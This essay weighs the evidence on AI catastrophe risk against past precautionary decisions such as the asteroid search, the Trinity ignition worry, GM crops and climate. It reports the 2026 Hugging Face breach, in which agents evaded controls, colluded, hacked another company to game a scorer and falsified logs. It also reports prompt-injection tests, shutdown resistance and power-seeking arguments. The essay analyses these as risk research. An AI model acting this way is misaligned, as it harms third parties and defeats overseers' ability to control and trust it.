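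In 1998, at the direction of Congress, NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide, which were thought large enough to cause a global disaster. It reached that goal around 2010. In a 2005 law, Congress directed NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres wide by 2020, but by the deadline astronomers had found fewer than half.

Searching for asteroids reduces the estimated risk from them. In *The Precipice* (2020) the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of being hit by an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide at about 1 in 6,000 in an average century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these, and none is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, and is about a twentieth of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000. Estimates for a single asteroid can also change quickly. In February 2025 astronomers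 put the chance that an object called 2024 YR4, about 60 metres wide, would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%. Within a week, more observations had cut this to almost nothing.

NASA spent little on its search for asteroids, about $4 million in 2009 and about $40 million in 2014. The National Research Council estimated in 2010 that asteroids kill an average of 91 people a year, a figure that spreads very rare disasters over very long periods. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, as American regulators often assume, the expected loss is about $910 million a year. A search that costs $4 million a year is therefore worth the money if it helps reduce that loss by half a per cent. Finding an asteroid saves lives only if someone can deflect it or evacuate the area. NASA first tested deflection in 2022, when its DART spacecraft shortened the time a small asteroid took to complete its orbit by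 about half an hour.

Congress missed its own deadline for the asteroid search by a wide margin, even though the search was very cheap and no industry stood to lose from it. Nobody had to prove that an asteroid was coming, and the probability of an impact could be calculated.

### Igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, at a secret meeting in Berkeley, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might set fire to the air. The explosion could heat nitrogen enough for its nuclei to fuse, and if fusion released energy faster than the air lost it, the reaction would spread through the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two concluded that they needed further experiments to confirm that this could not happen.

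Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not reach the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the air. He later said in an interview that he had been completely certain it would not ignite, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But his certainty came from theory. Physicists could test how fast a fireball loses energy, and Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, describes wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame that supported Compton's estimates. However, no one had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, which affects how fast the fireball would gain energy. As Wiescher and Langanke point out, the physicists could not call ignition impossible when they carried out the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945.

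The best-known version of the calculation is a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, a year after the test. Where they did not know a value, they chose the most dangerous one they thought credible. They assumed, for example, that nitrogen nuclei would fuse about as often as their size allowed, and that each fusion would release the maximum of 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). They then divided the rate at which hot air loses energy by the rate at which fusion produces it. If this ratio, which they called the *safety factor*, is above 1, the reaction dies out.

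The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it fell as the air got hotter. According to Wiescher, the report called it "disquieting" that the factor dropped to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. That energy corresponds to a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees, whereas Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of air heated by a bomb at a few million. The report's abstract, reproduced in part in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, adds that a further safety factor would apply even to much larger bombs, because electrons in the hot air would pass more of their energy to light.

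Konopinski, Marvin and Teller still did not claim to have proved the point. They concluded that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that more work was highly desirable. In October 1945 Teller had written to the physicist Enrico Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test in July than it would be for a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts.

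The measurements came in the 1950s, when the government built an accelerator at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, partly for this purpose. Alexander Zucker, the young physicist who ran the experiments, was not told what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed, while Wiescher writes that the results confirmed Teller's estimates. On either account, the danger was no greater than the physicists had calculated.

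Rudner asked how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the bomb would not destroy the earth. One possible answer comes second-hand from the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959. She reported that he would have stopped the project if the chance of such a disaster had been more than about three in a million. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that is about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting everyone who would never be born. Bethe denied that there had been any such probability.

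In September 2026 Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* cited this episode as an example for the debate about AI, arguing that the physicists of 1942 studied the danger until they had enough evidence to support a decision. The article responds to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. It agrees that such warnings deserve investigation, especially when they come from people with access to the most capable models. But it objects that almost any sacrifice looks acceptable when weighed against extinction, and it calls for analysts to assess demonstrated capability, likelihood and consequence separately.

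The article rightly separates the severity of an outcome from its likelihood, as Douglas did. It also responds to the objection that AI is too different from a bomb for the comparison to hold, arguing that the same discipline applies even if the technology differs. Gibbons (2026) is more critical of such comparisons, arguing in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that they are misdirecting AI policy.

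The history of Los Alamos supports the article less well than it seems to. The people who wanted to set off the bomb had to satisfy themselves that it was safe. Bethe and the others took Teller's idea that the air would burn seriously without first asking him for extraordinary evidence. If AI companies followed the same practice, developers would have to show that a new system could not do what Amodei fears, and anyone raising a plausible danger would only have to describe how it might happen. The physicists also judged their own case, in secret and during a war, and went ahead before anyone had made the key measurement.

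The Los Alamos physicists could set an upper limit on the danger, an advantage that AI developers lack. They did not need to know the true fusion rate if the fire would go out even at an exaggerated one. AI researchers have no comparable equation for what a capable system might do, so they cannot put in the worst credible values and show that the result is still safe. This makes the Los Alamos standard much harder to meet for AI, whichever side has to meet it.

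### Genetically modified crops

Europe and the United States looked at much the same evidence on genetically modified (GM) crops and made opposite rules. In 1986 the American government decided to regulate them under existing laws, based on each plant's properties rather than how it was made. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would treat most GM foods like any others. Companies voluntarily consulted the agency before selling a new one, but the law did not require them to prove first that it was safe. Other agencies still reviewed field trials and crops that produce their own insecticide.

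The European Union regulates genetically modified (GM) crops based on the method used to make them. Since 1990 anyone who wants to release a GM plant has needed approval, and since 2001 the rules have explicitly invoked the precautionary principle. Applicants must show that the plant is safe. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new GM crops. Many Europeans had lost faith in official reassurance after 1996, when the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had delayed approvals without justification and that several member countries had banned crops without an adequate risk assessment.

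Later reviews found little to support the fears about eating GM food. In 2010 the European Commission summed up 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 500 research groups, and concluded that GM organisms were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. In 2016 the US National Academies examined hundreds of studies and found no substantiated difference in health risk between GM and conventional food. But they also found that weeds and insects had evolved resistance to some of the herbicides and insecticides used with GM crops, creating a serious problem for farmers. They found no sign that GM crops had made American yields grow faster.

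The European rules were therefore probably stricter than the danger to consumers warranted, and they meant forgoing benefits. A 2014 review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average and cut pesticide use by 37%, with larger gains in developing countries. The best-known example of harm from delay is Golden Rice, which scientists modified to provide vitamin A. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that its delay had led to the loss of at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in India over a decade. They assumed the rice was ready to plant, but the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover have argued that breeders were still struggling to produce a variety that yielded well.

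The EU has not applied caution consistently. It imports millions of tonnes of GM soybeans every year to feed livestock, but 17 member countries have used a 2015 law to ban growing GM crops. In December 2025, more than three decades after the first EU directive on GM organisms, negotiators provisionally agreed on lighter rules for many plants made with newer gene-editing methods.

### The five decisions compared

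| Danger | Evidence at the time | Who had to prove what | Cost of acting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss (1987) | Known chemistry, unstable forecasts, no proven cause for the ozone hole | Mostly critics of CFCs, that they did harm | About $21 billion for the US | Later evidence showed the danger was worse than forecast; ozone is recovering |
| Nuclear waste (2001–2008) | Models that nobody can test over the full period | The government, that the site was safe | About $15 billion before the project stopped | No repository for spent fuel |
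| Asteroids (1998 on) | Counts of asteroids and orbital mechanics | Nobody | $4 million to $40 million a year | Most of the largest found, deadline missed for smaller ones |
| Atmospheric ignition (1942–45) | Theory with a cautious upper limit; fusion rate unmeasured | The bomb's makers, to themselves | Some calculation and experiment | No ignition; later measurements agreed |
| GM crops in Europe (1990 on) | No known harm to people who ate them | The applicant, that the crop was safe | Forgone harvests and slower innovation | Reviews found no added risk to health |

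In all five cases, governments made their decisions before the disaster had happened even once. Someone who refuses to consider any rule on AI until a system has caused a catastrophe is asking for more evidence than governments required in any of them. But in four of the cases, scientists could describe how the harm would come about and calculate something from that description. In the fifth, European regulators could test a GM crop for specific problems, such as a new allergen, but they went further and treated the whole method as suspect. This is the case where precaution looks least justified in hindsight.

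The burden of proof depended more on whether a product was already in use than on the strength of the evidence against it. Chemists had a detailed mechanism for ozone loss but still had to prove their case because CFCs were already widely sold, and critics of tobacco faced the same difficulty. Makers of GM crops had to prove that their products were safe because the crops were new, although nobody had shown that the food did any harm. Hundreds of millions of people already use AI, but the systems that cause the most alarm do not exist yet, so people can cite either precedent.

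The outcome of a decision is also a poor guide to whether it was reasonable. The asteroid search would have been worth its price even if it had found nothing, just as fire insurance is worth buying for a house that never burns. The Trinity test did no harm to the atmosphere, but that does not show that the physicists had enough evidence beforehand, and nobody would have survived to criticise them if they had been wrong.

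A precautionary rule does less damage when it is easy to change. The Montreal Protocol required governments to review its limits at least every four years, and they tightened the limits within three as the scientific evidence grew stronger. The European rules on GM crops had no comparable process for loosening restrictions as evidence of safety accumulated.

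## How does the evidence on AI risk compare with the evidence on climate?

People who think AI could cause a catastrophe point to what AI systems have already done, how they behave in laboratory tests and how fast they are improving, as well as to theoretical arguments and expert opinion. In 1990 climate scientists could use physics to estimate future warming from a measurement of carbon dioxide. AI researchers have no similar way to estimate the chance of a disaster from a test score, so each kind of evidence has to be weighed separately.

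### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI system that can use software tools and work through a long task with little supervision. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release (OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*).

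OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, look through the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

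Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce a passing answer to any task. But they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had found the answer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have cheated without attacking anyone.

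Some commentators see this as an ordinary engineering failure. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial first published by Bloomberg, argues that the recent incidents resulted less from mysterious new abilities than from flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can fix. Much of the record supports this. The test included broken tasks, the agents shared a software repository that did not keep them apart, and OpenAI missed several warning signs (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)). A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

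OpenAI did not accept that explanation of its own case. It concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend) as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and succeeded in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, though only on a small scale. This is a problem for the editorial because continuous monitoring, one of the fixes it recommends, depends on accurate records. The label "engineering failure" is also not very reassuring, since many of the worst industrial disasters were engineering failures.

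The breach shows that today's systems can cooperate in large numbers against their operators' wishes without anyone telling them to. It is weak evidence about extinction, because the agents were trying to pass a test and the attack subsided after many of their runs ended. It also doesn't show how common such behaviour is. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, but nobody can calculate a rate from these without knowing how many others went unnoticed.

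The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating, whereas climate scientists can measure temperatures without an oil company's permission. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted any important cuts. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

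### Tests and trends

Researchers can repeat a laboratory test and change one condition at a time, which they cannot do with a real cyberattack. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives results from CyberGym, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce known software flaws across 1,507 tasks. The best models of early 2026 succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 22.6% a year before. In other tests, attackers hid instructions in material that AI coding agents were reading and tricked the agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Some systems have also disobeyed safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

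Laboratory tests show what an AI system can do, or can be led to do, but they are a poor guide to how often it would do so in ordinary use. To test whether a system will resist being shut down, for example, a researcher has to invent a situation in which shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, and such situations may be rare outside the laboratory.

Evidence from AI tests is also harder to interpret because some models can recognise that they are being tested, whereas the atmosphere does not behave differently when someone measures it. A test can understate the risk, since a model may behave well because it has detected the test. It can also overstate the risk, since a model may misbehave in a contrived scenario because it treats the scenario as fiction. The companies that build the models also design most of the safety tests, and governments mainly see the results that developers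 choose to share.

The trends are easier to measure. Researchers time how long a skilled person takes to do various software tasks, then find the longest tasks that AI systems can complete reasonably often. The United Nations panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. Over two years, the tasks would become about 11 times longer at the slower rate and 64 times longer at the faster one. The trend could also level off, and researchers would have trouble telling exactly when, because AI systems now score almost perfectly on many standard tests.

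In climate science, the closest parallel to the growing length of tasks AI can complete is Keeling's record of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. Both show a steady rise in something that is not itself the harm. By 1990 scientists could roughly convert the rise in carbon dioxide into degrees of warming, but nobody can say how much more dangerous AI becomes each time the length of the tasks it can complete doubles.

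### The argument for loss of control

A theoretical argument connects an AI system's abilities to the danger it could pose. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument long before today's systems existed. Developers train an AI system to achieve goals, but they have no reliable way to check which goals it has learned. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on, has access to more computers and money, and can keep people from interfering. A system whose goal was slightly wrong would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even if it had no goal of harming anyone. If it were also much more capable than the people trying to correct it, they might never regain control.

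The United Nations panel adds that AI may speed up its own development. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to bring systems that can outwit people sooner. The panel also warns that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for care, but it does not mean that a disaster is likely.

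Someone who believed this argument before July 2026 would have expected something like the Hugging Face breach, in which agents sought access that nobody had given them and tried to hide what they had done, all for a test score. A sceptic could also have expected it, because OpenAI had lowered the safeguards on models that were good at hacking and given them hacking tasks, some of which could not be done honestly.

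The argument that people could lose control of AI may fail at several points. Training may instil the right goals well enough, or people may keep control of the hardware that every system needs. The argument also does not yield a probability, and so far nobody has turned it into a calculation like Arrhenius's for warming from carbon dioxide.

### What 272 experts thought

When there is no calculation, governments can ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

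The experts considered 24 risks, each rating only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, and again assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

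| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing the wrong goals | about 17% | 9% |

The average estimate under business as usual was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. These probabilities cannot be added, because one disaster could count under several categories.

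These figures are also not estimates of the chance of extinction. A million deaths would be horrifying, but that is about one person in 8,000. The definition also treats very different losses as equal. At the regulators' figure of $10 million per death, a million deaths would be a $10 trillion loss, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert who expected a very expensive wave of cyberattacks and one who expected a pandemic made with AI could have given the same answer. That may be why even false information scored 12.8%.

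Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accuracy, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may worry more than their colleagues do. Of the 826 people they invited by email or through other participants, 20% completed the survey. As few as 34 people rated some risks. Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for far worse events, such as the deaths of 800 million people, so the two sets of estimates don't directly contradict each other.

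The study includes an estimate of how much policy would help, which debates about AI usually lack. The experts thought that pragmatic measures would lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. If the loss were $100 billion, the least that counts as catastrophic, that reduction would be worth about $10 billion. Even if the experts overestimated the reduction tenfold, it would be worth $1 billion, far more than a reporting rule is likely to cost. But the experts were not told which measures to imagine or asked which ones would work, so their estimate does not justify any particular policy.

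An executive interviewed by TechTarget said that regulators would be "insanely aggressive" if aviation, nuclear power or medicine faced risks of this size. Saeri and colleagues similarly note that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. The comparison is right about size, but aviation regulators work from test results and accident records, while the 10% figure is an average of expert opinions. Someone could reasonably want action on AI at 10% while acknowledging that the number was not measured in the same way.

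### Who puts the evidence together

Two international groups now do for AI part of what the IPCC does for climate. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts. Governments requested this series of reports at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser. The report, published in February, concluded that current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, though they were improving at relevant skills such as working on their own. The Korea Times editorial cites it as one of several studies showing that experts do not agree that extinction is a realistic prospect. That is a fair reading, but experts have not agreed that it is unrealistic either.

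The other group is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is close to what Chatonsky asked for. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They first met on 3 March and published their preliminary report on 1 July. The panel found that AI is advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern it, and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. A full report is due in 2027 (United Nations (2026)). The panel is allowed to consider only non-military uses of AI. This is a large gap, because the experts in the Delphi study put weapons and cyberattacks near the top of their list.

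The International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel are both more independent of governments than the IPCC is. Governments nominate the IPCC's authors and approve its summaries line by line. This process is slow and can soften the wording, but it makes the result hard for governments to disown later. The AI report's writers had full discretion over its content, and the UN does not review or approve its panel's findings. This lets both groups work quickly, but no government has committed itself to their findings.

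The IPCC also reports uncertainty more exactly than the UN's AI panel does. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how IPCC authors argue until they agree and, where they can't, report how sure they are in standard terms such as "very likely", each tied to a range of probabilities. The AI panel warns in its summary that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". That wording gives no probability, so a reader who puts the chance at 1% and one who puts it at 50% could both agree with it.

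Bommasani, writing before the UN panel existed, considered the International AI Safety Report the best summary of the evidence but thought nobody was trying to form a consensus from it. He wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, to do this, though he acknowledged that the conference relies heavily on money from the AI industry. The UN panel has since taken on some of this work, because its mandate is to record where scientists agree and disagree. It has not yet had time for the repeated rounds of outside review that the IPCC's reports go through.

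The IPCC has published its main scientific assessments five to eight years apart. That pace would be too slow for AI. Even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI can do would grow about 380-fold in five years. Both AI groups plan to report about once a year, but even that may be too slow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face five months after the International AI Safety Report was published.

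### Do expert panels change anything?

When the UN panel's report came out, Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). Savage Minds' *The Lesson for AI From Climate* argues that knowing makes little difference. It calls the panel's work accurate and important but "almost certainly useless", because the IPCC has published excellent evidence since 1990 and global emissions have still risen by more than half. The essay concludes that people who want change should run for office instead of writing reports for officeholders.

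Nobody knows how much faster emissions would have risen without the IPCC, so their rise does not show that it had no effect. Another panel's 1988 report on ozone did change behaviour, since DuPont decided within days to give up CFCs. But DuPont had substitutes to sell. AI developers look more like oil companies in this respect, because a company that holds back a powerful model has no safer product that earns as much.

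So far, a scare has moved the American government to act on AI. TechTarget attributes an executive order, under which companies can voluntarily give the government early access to new AI models, largely to reports that one model could find and exploit software flaws with unprecedented speed. If that is typical, the wording of expert reports may matter less to AI policy than the next incident. This is an objection to relying on expert panels, but it doesn't affect the quality of their evidence.

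### Which climate should AI be compared with?

People who compare AI with climate change often don't specify which year's climate science they mean, and the result depends heavily on the year.

| | AI in 2026 | Climate in 1990 | Climate today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | Fraud, abusive images, break-ins and deaths linked to chatbots; no large-scale loss of control | Warming of 0.3–0.6°C, possibly natural | About 1.1°C of human-caused warming by the 2010s; cost still disputed |
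| Agreed mechanism | Yes for misuse; disputed for loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Validated models | None that predict catastrophe | Models not yet tested against later temperatures | Most past models did well once tested |
| Expert agreement | On rapid progress and weak safeguards, not on extinction | On the physics, not on whether human-caused warming had begun | On the human cause of warming |
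| Independence of those who measure | Low; developers design most tests and control access | High; mostly universities and public agencies | High |
| Speed of change | Task length doubles every 4–7 months | Forecast of 0.3°C per decade | About 0.2°C per decade |

The fair comparison is between the evidence on AI risk now and the evidence on climate in 1990, because governments agreed to the climate convention without today's climate science. They adopted even the costlier Kyoto Protocol only two years after the IPCC's first cautious finding of human influence on the climate. Demanding that AI researchers match the right-hand column before governments do anything asks more of them than climate scientists had to provide.

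The evidence on AI misuse in 2026 is arguably better than the evidence on climate change was in 1990. People generally agree on how a cyberattack does damage, and investigators have studied real ones, whereas in 1990 nobody could prove that human-caused warming had begun.

The evidence on loss of control is weaker than the evidence on climate. By 1990 scientists had already measured a small amount of the warming they were forecasting, even if they could not prove what had caused it. The two sides disagree about whether the Hugging Face breach was a small example of the loss of control people fear or only a badly run test. The extinction scenario is more like Teller's worry in 1942 that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, before anyone had calculated an upper limit on the danger.

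Choosing 1990 also biases the comparison in favor of the AI warnings, because the climate scientists turned out to be broadly right. Other early warnings, such as those about eating GM food, have held up much less well. Although the comparison can show how much evidence governments once accepted, it can't show that the AI warnings will come true.

Governments responded to the 1990 evidence on warming mostly with paperwork. The equivalent for AI would be rules that make developers report serious incidents and let outsiders test their models. These rules would also begin to address the lack of independent measurement, which is the weakest part of the evidence on AI. The evidence for loss of control is weaker than the evidence for warming was in 1990, but such rules cost little enough that they would not require evidence as strong.

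## Does a risk need a tested model before it deserves action?

In May 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen said on the podcast EconTalk that he had been asking well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI might end the world, and that nobody had one, even after about twenty years of serious discussion. Climate change and COVID, he said, had many models that anyone could examine and compare with data. He added that he was inviting the people worried about AI to "join the discourse of science", not dismissing their idea. The LessWrong post *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* quotes the exchange and collects replies to it.

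In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen (2023) reposted the show's description of his position that people worried about AI risk needed a more convincing case and were too willing to "reduce freedom and empower the state" over a risk that is far from certain.

Cowen was asking for a model that had passed tests. Climate scientists could have offered a model in 1990 but not a tested one, because most of the tests came after governments had signed the climate convention. Pandemic models are harder to test than he implied. In March 2020 a team at Imperial College London forecast about 2.2 million American deaths from COVID if nobody tried to slow it. People did slow it, so nobody will know how accurate the forecast was. It's reasonable to ask AI researchers for a model, but anyone who insists on a tested one is asking for more than governments had when they first acted on climate.

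### Attempts to supply a model

One LessWrong commenter thought it made no sense to ask for a tested model of this kind of danger. The commenter imagined someone ten million years ago trying to warn that the descendants of chimpanzees might threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and there was no trend of chimpanzees killing more sloths each year. The warning would have been correct, since humans probably did help to wipe out the ground sloths, but its only support would have been a speculative story about chimpanzees inventing weapons. The analogy shows that a warning can be true without a model, but it doesn't help anyone tell which warnings are true, because a story about the descendants of bears would have sounded just as good at the time.

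Another commenter suggested what a useful model would contain. Much of the fear concerns *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses the gain to improve itself further. In Factorio, a video game about building factories, mining machines supply the material for more mining machines, and their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, can also improve itself, but each round adds less, so growth doesn't become explosive. Whether AI is more like the mines or the compiler depends on how much improvement each extra unit of effort produces, which people could measure. The commenter offered $300 for a model of this, but said a model would need more work if it implied that a self-improving AI should have taken over in 1982.

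Someone else built a simulation in which AI systems at first became better aligned, then rapidly became worse once their skill at deception outgrew people's ability to oversee them. He sent it to Cowen, who agreed it was cool but "not actual evidence". That seems right, since such a simulation shows only what follows from its assumptions.

When the same challenge appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter suggested a 2022 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

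| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build AI systems that plan and are highly capable | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| They go on to disempower humanity permanently | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

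Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%, though Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. The result is sensitive to small errors in these probabilities, because the errors multiply too. If each of the first five is ten percentage points lower, the result falls to about 2%, and if each is ten points higher, it rises to about 12%. The commenter who suggested Carlsmith's report doubted both that Cowen would like it and that a chain of steps suits a danger that might arrive by several routes. The calculation leaves out any route that skips one of the six steps.

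Bates noted in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that people's estimates for such steps can differ by orders of magnitude, and argued that simple averages are then misleading. His best estimate for the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. The result depends heavily on the averaging method. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5%, while the geometric average, which multiplies the two and takes the square root, is 1%. Readers disputed whether he had good enough reason to prefer the geometric average, and no data can settle that question.

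Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, also wrote down every assumption he could, though he says he isn't confident in the answer. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, lists four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban could stop it, an extremely powerful AI could have harmless goals, or people could reliably detect and disable one with harmful goals. Disaster requires all four to fail. Giving each an even chance of failing puts the chance of disaster at 6%, while giving each a 90% chance of failing puts it at 66%.

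These attempts partly meet Cowen's demand, because a critic can now point to the step he rejects. But their inputs are still guesses, and an estimate built from six guesses is not obviously better than a single guess. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought modelling premature for this reason, and called it "pretense of knowledge". Economists have since published formal models that weigh AI's benefits against extinction, but these take the probability of extinction as an input.

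Cowen has high expectations for AI. According to the Cato Institute, he signed a 2026 statement with Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could bring great wealth and large-scale job losses. The statement concerns the economy, so it doesn't resolve his question about extinction.

### Uncertainty is not safety

Earlier in 2023 Cowen had made a different argument on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He wrote that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press, so extinction is one distant possibility among many and society should "take the plunge". Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that since nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody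 would find it comforting that its plans were unknown. Listing 99 harmless reasons for the visit and one lethal one would not show that the risk was 1%, since nothing makes the hundred reasons equally likely.

Alexander also recalls the early weeks of COVID, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

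Alexander is right about the fallacy, but his own rule for total uncertainty is not much better. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and needs a specific case for any other figure. But the statements that the ship will kill us, that it is empty and that it has come to trade can't each have a 50% chance, because at most one of them can be true. Ignorance alone doesn't justify any particular probability, reassuring or alarming. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%, which he says he reached after a lot of thought, but he doesn't show how in this essay.

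Instead, people often try to estimate the chance of a new event from a set of past cases, called a *reference class*. Alexander shows how easily this goes wrong, because different classes can give very different estimates. Humanity has made perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, and none has killed everyone. But about a dozen times, a species of early human gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the more intelligent species replaced the older one.

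Laplace's rule of succession, an old formula, gives very different estimates for these two histories. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens next time at (s + 1)/(n + 2). For the inventions that is 1/102, or about 1%. For the successor species it is 13/14, or about 93%. AI is plausibly a member of both classes, and the rule doesn't determine which one matters. People on LessWrong call arguing back and forth over which class to use "reference class tennis".

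*The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, 2026) offers another class, made up of popular predictions that industrial technology was about to destroy civilisation. It includes predictions about nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming, followed by fear of AI. None of the disasters predicted before AI has happened. The article accepts that each prediction needs its own evaluation, but focuses more on why such fears spread.

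This record is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. By Laplace's rule, four failed predictions in a row would still leave a 17% chance that the fifth comes true, which is higher than most people's estimate for AI. The list also combines cases that should be kept separate. Scientists never forecast that warming would soon make the planet too hot for human life, and what they did forecast has largely come true. A nuclear war has not happened, but it easily could have. The list also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it.

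### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

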